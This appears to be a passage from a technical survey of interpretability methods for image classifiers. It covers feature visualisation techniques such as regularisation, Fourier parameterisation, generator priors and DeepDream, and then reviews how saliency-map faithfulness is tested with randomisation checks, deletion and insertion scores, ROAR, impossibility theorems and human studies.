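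The noise does excite the feature, so it solves the problem as stated. But ordinary photographs rarely contain such patterns, so the noise helps little to explain why the feature responds to ordinary photographs. Every remedy therefore adds information about what images normally look like, and some of what the viewer sees comes from that information.

### Penalties and random shifts

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

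R(x) = Σ_ij ((x_i,j+1 − x_ij)² + (x_i+1,j − x_ij)²)^(β/2)

In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, raised to a power β. They found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in the image, while β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred edges. If a row of pixels rises from 0 to 10, the penalty with β = 1 is 10 whether the rise happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 1. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the single jump but still 10 for the ten steps, which favours a gradual slope. They also penalised the sixth power of each pixel value, which keeps brightness within a normal range.

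Earlier images had been hard to recognise, so *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced further remedies. One was to blur the image slightly during optimisation, which also removes real edges. Penalties and blurring both make the image smoother, so a smooth area is weak evidence that the feature prefers smooth surfaces.

Transformation robustness instead requires the image to excite the feature even after small random changes. Before each step, the method randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image, so in effect it maximises the average response over these changes. Suppose a feature has weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 on four neighbouring pixels. An alternating pattern that matches these weights gives a response of 4, but shifting it by one pixel gives −4, so the two responses average to zero. A broad shape changes little under the same shift, so averaging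 removes little of its contribution.

Randomly shifting and rotating the image assumes that position and angle don't matter within the chosen range. If a feature did depend on an exact alignment with the pixel grid, the resulting picture wouldn't show it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, found that random shifts made images crisper but left unnatural colours and repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. They reduced the repetition by giving the centre of the image more optimisation steps than the edges. This usually produced a single object, whose central position was a result of the procedure.

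### Fourier coefficients instead of pixels

We can describe any image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of brightness to pixel-sized ripples. Olah and colleagues optimise the strengths of these waves, the Fourier coefficients, and rescale them to match the balance of coarse and fine detail in natural images. If b_k is a wave and s_k its scale, the image is

x = Σ_k s_k z_k b_k

and the optimiser changes z_k. A gradient step then changes the wave's actual strength in proportion to s_k². With scales of 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, the same gradient moves the fine wave a hundred times less. They treat colours similarly, using the correlations between red, green and blue in the training set.

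The change of coordinates makes noise form more slowly but doesn't prevent it. The maxima are the same, although the optimiser may reach different ones. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also regularises it. Images from ordinary ascent kept improving as the researchers increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it is merely slow. But the method also seemed to reduce noise when they turned off every other measure against it.

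The scales s_k supply the preference for coarse detail, which comes from natural images. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*) leave the scales out of the update and credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing noise. That can't be the whole explanation for plain gradient ascent, because an unscaled Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates and leaves the direction of steepest ascent unchanged. MACO, a method from 2023, goes further than scaling by fixing the strength of every wave to that of natural images and optimising only the positions of the waves.

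*Feature Visualization* combines this approach with random transformations over 2,560 steps. The transformations are shifts of up to 16 pixels and then up to 8 more, changes in size of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

### Generator networks

The strongest remedy confines the search to images that another network can draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a vector y, the code, into an image. They searched for the code that maximises

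f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

with λ = 0.005. The gradient runs from the feature back through the image and the generator to the code, and the weights of both networks stay fixed.

The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the sixth-layer activations of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. It was trained to produce images that were close to the original in pixels and in a network's activations, and that another network couldn't distinguish from real photographs. The resulting images had natural colours and coherent objects. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose the optimisation settings by how good the images looked, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it excited the unit.

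Some of what appears in a synthesised picture may come from the generator rather than the network being visualised. To test this, researchers trained three new networks on 2,000 classes each. Half the classes contained ordinary photographs, and the other half contained altered copies. The copies were cut into quarters and rearranged for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, the pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, so the generator doesn't impose whole objects, normal colours and sharpness regardless of what the network has learned. The test doesn't show that every detail in an ordinary visualisation comes from the network. All three networks also shared CaffeNet's architecture, and image quality fell when the researchers visualised GoogLeNet and fell further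 with ResNet.

A related experiment looked at classes whose synthesised pictures showed only fragments, such as fur without a dog. Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed the whole bus in the standard view, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird that the method rendered well. When the researchers moved the standard views of five classes that had produced fragments into separate classes and retrained the network, the pictures for the new classes showed whole objects.

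### Objectives, diversity and real examples

*Feature Visualization* applies these techniques to InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) and distinguishes several quantities to maximise. As before, A_k,ij is the activation of channel k at position (i, j).

| Objective | Quantity | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A_k,ij | The pattern at one position, within the unit's receptive field |
| Channel | Σ_ij A_k,ij | The pattern anywhere, including repeated copies |
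| Class logit | S_c | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | softmax of the logits | Evidence for the class or against the others |
| Whole layer | Σ_kij A_k,ij² | Anything that excites the layer |

Most of the article's pictures use the channel objective. The same method can be applied to a direction v by maximising the response along v, summed over the grid. When Olah and colleagues added a channel for "black and white" to one for "mosaic", the resulting image was a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often gave interpretable images too, but less often than single channels. Zhu and Cangelosi sum one entry of the token vectors over all tokens in a vision transformer. Their class images for a transformer were more diffuse than those for three convolutional networks.

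One picture may show only part of what excites a feature. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise several images at once and add a term that rewards differences between them. For image a, let G_a be a table whose entry for channels k and m is the sum over positions of A_k,ij A_m,ij. The diversity term is

C = −Σ_a Σ_b≠a cos(G_a, G_b)

where the cosine is 1 if two tables are proportional. The tables record which channels are active together but not where. Moving the same texture to another corner therefore earns no reward, while a different texture does.

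For one channel, the ordinary visualisation showed eyes and downward curves, as if the channel responded to the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that fur texture mattered most. The top-activating examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. Because the diversity term pushes images to differ, it can add unrelated content, such as eyes, and it doesn't necessarily sort the images into natural categories, such as soccer balls and golf balls.

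Visualisations and real examples work better together. Real examples cover the whole range from weak to strong responses and can refute a guess based on a synthetic image, but they don't separate what excites the feature from what merely accompanies it. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass excites a unit, the grass may or may not matter. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised an image for the lawn-mower class that contained grass, which is better evidence that the grass contributed. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) reports a similar case, in which a network's synthesised images of dumbbells included arms. From 2020 onwards, experiments with human participants compared how well synthetic and real images help people predict a feature's responses.

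### Recreating the given image from its activations

Two early methods began with a particular image. Feature inversion asks what a layer's activations preserve of it. Mahendran and Vedaldi take the activations Φ(x₀) of a photograph x₀, start from noise and minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

where R stands for the penalties described earlier. They inverted every layer of a network much like CaffeNet for 100 photographs. From the convolutional layers they recovered recognisable photographs that grew fuzzier with depth. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every position, and from these they recovered similar parts in a different arrangement. One photograph of a flamingo came back as several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and scales.

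Reconstructions that match a photograph's activations more closely can be harder to recognise. At the last layer, the average mismatch was 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs' activations. Making the smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker reduced the mismatch to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled natural ones. Even a real photograph's activations therefore don't determine a natural image without an added constraint such as the smoothness penalty.

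Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from a network's activations, and recovered colours and rough contours even from the class probabilities. The trained network is much faster than optimisation, but it tends to return an average of the images that could have produced its input.

Inversion shows what all the activations of a layer together retain about a particular photograph, so it doesn't isolate any one feature. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes a version that matches only selected activations. If we select just one, a vast number of images match it, and the penalty largely determines which of them the method produces.

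### DeepDream

DeepDream, which Mordvintsev and colleagues published in June 2015 and named in a code release two weeks later, starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer detects in it. It maximises the whole-layer objective in the table, whose gradient is

Σ_kij 2 A_k,ij ∂A_k,ij/∂x

Each activation therefore influences the step in proportion to its current size. Suppose a cloud excites a "bird" unit at 3 and a "tower" unit at 1. The bird unit's gradient gets three times the weight of the tower unit's, and six times the weight if later steps raise the bird unit to 6 and leave the tower unit at 1. This feedback can turn a faint resemblance into a detailed bird. Lower layers add strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers add whole objects.

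In their 2015 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi use a related objective called caricaturisation. It weights each activation by its value in the original photograph, with negative values set to zero, so the ratio in the example stays at three to one.

Both methods show how a layer responds to the photograph, but neither isolates a single feature. If a bird appears in the cloud, many units may have contributed to it. The bird's details also may not match anything in the photograph, because the feedback loop responds to what it has already added. The network that produced such birds had learned mostly from pictures of animals.

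### Features with several facets

To explain a feature's response to a photograph, one could start from the photograph and maximise that single feature, or compare the photograph with the feature's ordinary visualisation. The comparison fails for features that respond to several kinds of object. *Feature Visualization* shows a channel in InceptionV1 that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. If such a channel's response could reach 10 for cats but only 8 for cars, the image that maximises it would show a cat whatever the photograph shows, because the optimisation doesn't use the photograph.

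Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's multifaceted feature visualisation makes a separate picture for each kind of image that excites a feature. For a class, it takes about 1,300 training images and records each image's 4,096 activations in the seventh layer. It compresses each set of activations to 50 numbers and then to two, and groups the images into ten clusters. It then runs activation maximisation for each cluster, starting from the average of the 15 images nearest the cluster's centre. For an internal unit, the method clusters the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that excite the unit most.

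Images synthesised to excite the "grocery store" logit showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. The network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first for some of these images and "grocery store" second. A picture of fruit would do little to explain why a photograph of a shopfront raised this logit.

Choosing the facet closest to the photograph helps, but it only suggests what made the feature respond. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and each cluster groups images that are similar across thousands of activations, most of which may be irrelevant to the feature. One unit in the sixth layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. The optimisation always produced something like a turtle with goggles, even from starting images as different as faces and cars. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune then tried deconvnet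 and LRP heatmaps on the photographs. The LRP maps marked outlines of very different shapes, and the researchers couldn't determine whether the unit responded to a circular, goggle-like curve or to the objects themselves.

Starting from the photograph doesn't solve the problem either, because nothing keeps the result close to it. The optimisation redrew the birds in a photograph of ostriches and added more. It turned a stuffed pepper into a whole one, and it added more fish instead of reels to a photograph of a fish from the "fishing reel" class. When the researchers maximised the "ostrich" logit, some images of other animals turned into ostriches. For internal units, they tried to prevent this drift by penalising changes in high-level activations, but had no success in preliminary experiments. Feature accentuation, from 2024, penalises changes in early-layer activations instead.

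## Testing whether heatmaps are faithful, from 2018

A heatmap may mark an iguana's head because the network relied on the head, or because the method marks anything with strong outlines. The map looks the same in both cases, so researchers need tests that don't depend on its appearance. Some tests change the network and check whether the map changes too. Others change the image where the map is brightest and check whether the response falls.

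### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after replacing learned weights with random ones. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. In the cascading version of the test, they started by randomising the layer nearest the output and worked down until no trained weights remained. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

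"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests whether a map depends on the labels. It compares maps from two networks, one trained on the correct labels and the other trained on the same images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The second network can only guess on new images. If a method gives the same map for both networks, the map can't explain any real relation between images and labels. For example, if a heatmap of a CT scan stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it would explain nothing about the diagnosis.

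The experiments used the classifier Inception v3 on photographs and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, with and without the signs, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random.

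With integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the heatmap of a photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, with black as zero, only the digit gets nonzero scores, even if the gradient is pure noise.

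### Why some maps follow edges

Adebayo and colleagues found that several maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical algorithm that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a network. They traced part of the resemblance to the convolutional structure. A simple example is a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The filter has the arbitrary weights (1, −1, 0.5) and slides along a row of pixels whose brightness jumps from 1 to 5.

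The filter's output is positive everywhere except at the first bright pixel, where it is 1 − 5 + 2.5 = −1.5 and the ReLU sets it to zero. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the weights that connect it to active units, which is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 in flat areas. The inactive unit at the jump changes the gradients of the last dark pixel and the first two bright ones to −0.5, 1.5 and 0. The map therefore marks the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same happens in deeper networks, where the plain gradient does pass their test.

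Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation fails. They prove that in a small convolutional network with many random filters, it approximately returns the input image, whichever class logit it starts from. For any patch of the image, the forward ReLU leaves active only the filters that have a positive dot product with the patch. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals in the backward pass, so it adds up the active filters with positive weights only.

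Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and the active filters are (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the signals passed down from one class are 3 and 2, the weighted sum of the filters is (5, 1). If those from another class are 2 and 3, the sum is (5, −1). Both sums point nearly along the patch. The gradient keeps negative signals, so signals of 3 and −2 give (1, 5), which points in a very different direction. With more filters, the components perpendicular to the patch cancel better, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for 3×3 colour patches. The deconvnet returns noise in this small network, but it also recovers the image when max-pooling is added.

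The proof assumes random weights, but Nie and colleagues saw the same behaviour in VGG-16, a trained classifier. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps were almost the same for randomly chosen logits as for the largest one, whereas the gradient map changed greatly.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) identifies a different reason why several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) fail. With α = 1 and β = 0, the αβ-rule splits relevance only into positive shares, and repeated splitting averages out differences in where the relevance started. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. Relevance that starts entirely in one unit is then split 60/40 after one layer and 52/48 after two.

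| Layers passed | Starting from unit 1 | Starting from unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the two units have nearly the same map. In VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues found the same convergence with the common setting α = 2, β = 1, so subtracting some negative relevance doesn't necessarily prevent it. The basic LRP rule avoids this convergence because on ReLU networks it amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image, also avoids it because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well.

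### What the randomisation test can show

Later researchers disputed both the results and their meaning. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients pass the cascading test if one compares signed scores instead of absolute ones, which agrees with the numbers Adebayo and colleagues had reported. The disagreement is over whether to judge the map by its scores or by what a person sees in it.

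*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. In a photograph with one central object, a trained and a random network may both produce maps that mark the object, because there is little else to mark. Its experiments use images that contain two things, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps marked whichever object determined the label, and both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed. This shows that guided backpropagation depends on training in some way, but not that it can separate two logits of the same network, which Nie and colleagues found it failed to do.

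Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between randomisation tests and occlusion tests. In 1,000 photographs, they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients on this measure, although they do worse under randomisation.

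One cause lies in how SSIM scores noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is near zero, which is the best possible result in the randomisation test. A method can therefore improve its score by adding noise to its maps. Gradient maps are naturally noisy and benefit from this.

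Binder and colleagues also show that randomising a network from the top down leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the intact lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, random layers above them cannot make the output depend on it. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. When two equally large groups of units feed a unit with random weights, and one group is five times as active as the other, the weak group's contribution exceeds a positive contribution from the strong group only about 6% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, the output may hardly change, so a faithful map should hardly change either. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34 and found that the logits before and after were still clearly correlated.

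They conclude that the test can show whether a map depends on the weights, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. That seems right, and the case against guided backpropagation still largely holds. Its failure is compatible with its good score on blurred regions, because in a photograph with one animal, any map that marks the animal will do well when those pixels are hidden, even if the method would produce the same map for every class.

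### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed deletion and insertion scores together with their random-mask method RISE in 2018. The deletion score comes from removing pixels or patches in the order of their rank in the map, highest first, and recording the response after each removal. If the map is faithful, the response should fall quickly. With r_k for the response after k of N removals, the normalised area under the curve is

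D = (r_0/2 + r_1 + … + r_(N−1) + r_N/2) / (N r_0)

and lower is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a higher area is better.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on an image with four patches. Removing the patches in the order given by map P lowers the activation to 3, 1, 0 and 0. Removing them in the order given by map Q, which is the reverse, lowers it to 7, 6, 2 and 0.

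| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map P | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Deletion, map Q | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Insertion, map P | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.59 |
| Insertion, map Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0.25 |

Map P scores better on both deletion and insertion. The same numbers appear twice because restoring patches in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the reverse order. Even so, deletion and insertion do not always agree on which of two maps is better. For example, the earlier feature has an activation of 1 if either patch A or patch B is visible, and patch C is irrelevant. The order A, B, C has a deletion area of 0.5, compared with 0.83 for A, C, B, but both have an insertion area of 0.83 because restoring A is enough to activate the feature. If the feature instead needs both A and B, removing A alone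 reduces its activation to 0, so the two orders tie on deletion and differ only on insertion.

Both scores use only the map's ranking of the pixels. A map that gives one patch 0.99 and the rest almost nothing gets the same scores as one that spreads its values evenly, if both rank the pixels in the same order. The scores also depend on what replaces a deleted pixel.

### Images the network never saw

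A photograph with black squares in it is unlike anything in the training set, so when the squares lower a feature's activation, the cause may be the evidence they hide or the squares themselves. If a black square lowers the activation by 2 wherever it is placed, even an empty patch of sky will seem important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced a test called ROAR in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They removed the highest-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trained a new network on the results and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, any loss of accuracy should come from the lost information rather than from the images being unfamiliar. Several common methods did about as well as a random ranking.

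ROAR takes a lot of compute because each combination of method and share of removed pixels needs its own network, so testing seven methods at five shares means training 35 networks. These networks also differ from the one being explained. Suppose the original network relied on patch A and ignored an equally informative patch B. A faithful map marks A, but once A is removed, the retrained network can learn to use B and lose no accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct map a poor score. ROAR is even harder to apply to an internal feature, because after retraining from scratch, no unit in the new network needs to correspond to the original one.

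Rong, Leemann and colleagues, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), pointed out that the shape of the removed region carries information. If the pixels selected by a map form the shape of a bird, a retrained network can recognise the bird from the outline of the hole. Their alternative, ROAD, keeps the original network and fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the hole is harder to see. This avoids retraining, but the filled image may still be unusual, and it keeps the broad colours of the original, as a blurred baseline does.

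Another option is to build images in which the evidence is known. FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, consists of computer-drawn birds with interchangeable beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. Researchers can draw the same bird without its beak and measure how much the network relied on the beak. The training data includes birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to the network. But the networks have to be trained on cartoon birds, and a method that works on them may fail on photographs, where evidence rarely comes in separate parts. Knowing each part's effect also doesn't determine how to divide credit between parts that only matter together.

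### How the test changes the ranking

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much such choices matter on a medical task. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and applied several heatmap methods to 116 test scans. They replaced deleted patches with very dark values, very bright values or the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which removes a patch by preventing the transformer from attending to it, so no replacement value is needed. The table gives deletion areas for four of the rankings.

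| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method barely beats a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. This is probably because a few black patches disturb the network so much that their location hardly matters. The same methods do far better than random with attention masking.

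Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but their deletion results support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which multiplies attention matrices weighted by their gradients, are the top two methods under every replacement, and their confidence intervals always overlap. The choice of replacement mainly affects how clearly the test separates good maps from bad ones. Other choices change the order more visibly. Gradient Attention Rollout is ahead when only the first 30% of removals are counted, while Grad-CAM is ahead on insertion.

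Much of a good score can come from computing the map for a specific class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475. This was worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's plain attention weights, which don't depend on the class. The study covers one task and one network with an accuracy of only 57%, so its rankings may not hold for stronger models.

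*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper disagreement between deletion and insertion for segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. Its benchmark deletes or inserts the top 20% of pixels inside an object and measures the average class probability over that object. A method that masks squares of a grid one at a time caused the largest drop on deletion but came last of four on insertion, with a gain of 0.097 on one dataset, compared with 0.281 for a version of Grad-CAM. The size of this gap is uncertain because the spread between runs was large, at 0.196 for the Grad-CAM version. Sakib and colleagues attribute the reversal to the breadth of the maps, since restoring a broad area brings back more of the object than restoring a few decisive fragments. They therefore treat insertion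 as a supplementary check.

The grid method's success on the deletion test is also less impressive than it sounds, because the method builds its map by masking regions and recording the drop in probability, which is almost exactly what the test does.

### Maps trained on the scores

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, take this to its conclusion and train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. The obstacle is that the scores depend on sorting. Raising a region's value from 0.3 to 0.4 changes nothing unless it overtakes another region, so there is usually no gradient to follow. They replace the sort with a soft version in which a region can belong partly to the top k. The deleted image is then a blend that changes smoothly with the map, and the explaining network learns by minimising

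λ_1 · deletion area − λ_2 · insertion area

while the weights of the classifier stay fixed. Once trained, it produces a map in a single pass. It can also take a few further gradient steps on the image at hand. The table compares it with other methods on the transformer ViT-B/16, averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements. TIS removes subsets of patch tokens and measures the effect on the output, and MDA optimises the scores separately for each image. The average drop is the percentage of confidence lost when one multiplies the image by the map, scaled from 0 to 1.

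| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9 | 0.25 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 | 1.17 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 | 13.65 |
| Trained explainer | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 | 0.02 |
| Trained explainer, three further steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5 | 0.55 |

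Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search for good masks directly. They divide the image into regions, sample many sets of k regions, and record the model's response when only the regions in each set are visible. They then sample more often from the regions that appear in the sets with the highest responses. The insertion score is an average of the same kind of response that they maximise. For one wrong answer by a model that handles images and text, starting from the best set raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

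A low deletion area obtained in this way still shows that replacing these pixels in this manner changes the output quickly. But the score now measures how well the search succeeded and no longer tests the map independently. The search can exploit anything that lowers the score, including patterns of deletion that confuse the network without removing evidence. Schinagl and colleagues train on regions instead of single pixels because otherwise the explaining network could learn to exploit weaknesses of the classifier's architecture.

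Doing well on the targeted scores doesn't guarantee doing well on others. MDA beats integrated gradients on deletion and insertion, but loses more than twice as much confidence on the average drop. This may be partly because the average drop depends on the map's values as well as their order. The trained explainer does better on the average drop, and Schinagl and colleagues report that it also leads on ROAD and on a test of how well maps match object outlines. Its sharp outlines are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look, because the explainer processes the image with DINOv3, a separate vision model, and some of the outlines may come from that model rather than from anything the classifier uses.

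Gu and colleagues tried to repair wrong answers from two models that handle images and text. Applying a single mask corrected 94% of these answers in one model and 96% in the other. This shows that the masks can change the models' behaviour, but not that the masked regions have the same meaning in the models as they do for a person.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

If a method's scores don't contain the answer to the user's question, better tests won't help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can happen with any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages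 the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the others, meet both conditions. The theorems also assume that the model comes from a moderately rich family of functions, as neural networks do.

A feature with a single input x shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the given value 1, and compare

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both f and g are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the given value, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 for both. But if x rises slightly, to 1.01, f rises to 1.01 while g falls to about 0.99. Someone who knows only the score can do no better than guess the direction of the change. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such failures affect several uses of attribution: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding spurious features, and advising people how to change an unfavourable decision.

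The theorems show that complete and linear methods can fail, but not that they fail on every network. They also don't cover methods that lack one of these properties, such as the plain gradient, which isn't complete and whose values of 1 and −1 give the right answer in this example. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. In the example, two evaluations are enough. For an image, the question might be whether removing the iguana's stripes lowers the activation, and the direct method is to remove them and measure the activation again.

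*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a single ranking of inputs by importance can't be right for two equally accurate models if they rely on two nearly identical inputs in opposite orders. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so this is a reason not to expect two retrained networks to share a heatmap. The result doesn't rule out explaining one fixed network, and the paper's examples are decision trees and linear models, not image classifiers.

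### Whether heatmaps help people

A faithful heatmap can still be useless to its reader. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues showed 1,150 participants images with a classifier's decisions, some with heatmaps and some without, then asked them to predict its decisions on new images. The heatmaps helped when the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and when it identified leaves by details that untrained people don't know to look for. None of the methods helped on a set of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Standard faithfulness scores poorly predicted which methods helped.

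The results may differ because location was the missing information in only one of the tasks. A map that marks the snow in a photo of a wolf can show that the classifier uses snow to identify wolves, but marking the location adds no information when the classifier confuses two similar objects in the same place.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (2021), Giang Nguyen, Kim and Anh Nguyen asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to accept or reject a classifier's label. Heatmaps helped no more than showing similar training images. For dog breeds, people with heatmaps were less accurate than the classifier on its own. Automatic scores again correlated poorly with how well people performed.

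HIVE, a study by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), tested whether people can use an explanation to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Participants tended to believe the explanations even when the prediction was wrong. In one task, they saw Grad-CAM maps for several classes and had to pick the class the network had predicted, but the maps were often too similar for them to do so reliably.

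All three studies are about class predictions, where people can use their own knowledge of the object. They don't show how well a heatmap helps someone predict an internal feature, which may not correspond to anything people have a name for.

### Tests on internal features

The randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues start from the network's outputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to networks that locate objects, and also starts from the outputs. The cascading test needs a change for a feature in a middle layer, because the feature's activation doesn't depend on the layers above it, so its map should stay the same until the randomisation reaches the feature's own layer. One can instead randomise the layers below, or keep the network intact and replace the feature's direction v with a random direction. If the map hardly changes, it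 doesn't explain that feature.

Sixt and colleagues' convergence measure does almost exactly this. They start the backward pass at an inner layer with random relevance vectors and track how similar the results become as the pass moves toward the input. With most modified backpropagation rules the results converge, so two features deep in the network can receive nearly the same map. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2016, when Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that some backpropagation methods do not distinguish well between individual units.

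*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) traces maps back from every layer of VGG-16, separately for the strongest 10% of activations and the weakest 10% that are above zero. It measures how closely each map resembles the input image. The difference between strong and weak activations was most noticeable in the bottom layers. If a barely active unit in a higher layer yields as detailed a map as a strongly active one, the detail is little evidence of what activated the unit.

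When Binder and colleagues ran LRP from the summed activations of layer 12 in VGG-16, the lake and the grass in their photographs already received little relevance. A map for the class logit therefore gets part of its shape from the middle of the network. But the sum combines every channel in the layer, so this experiment doesn't test whether LRP can separate one feature from another.

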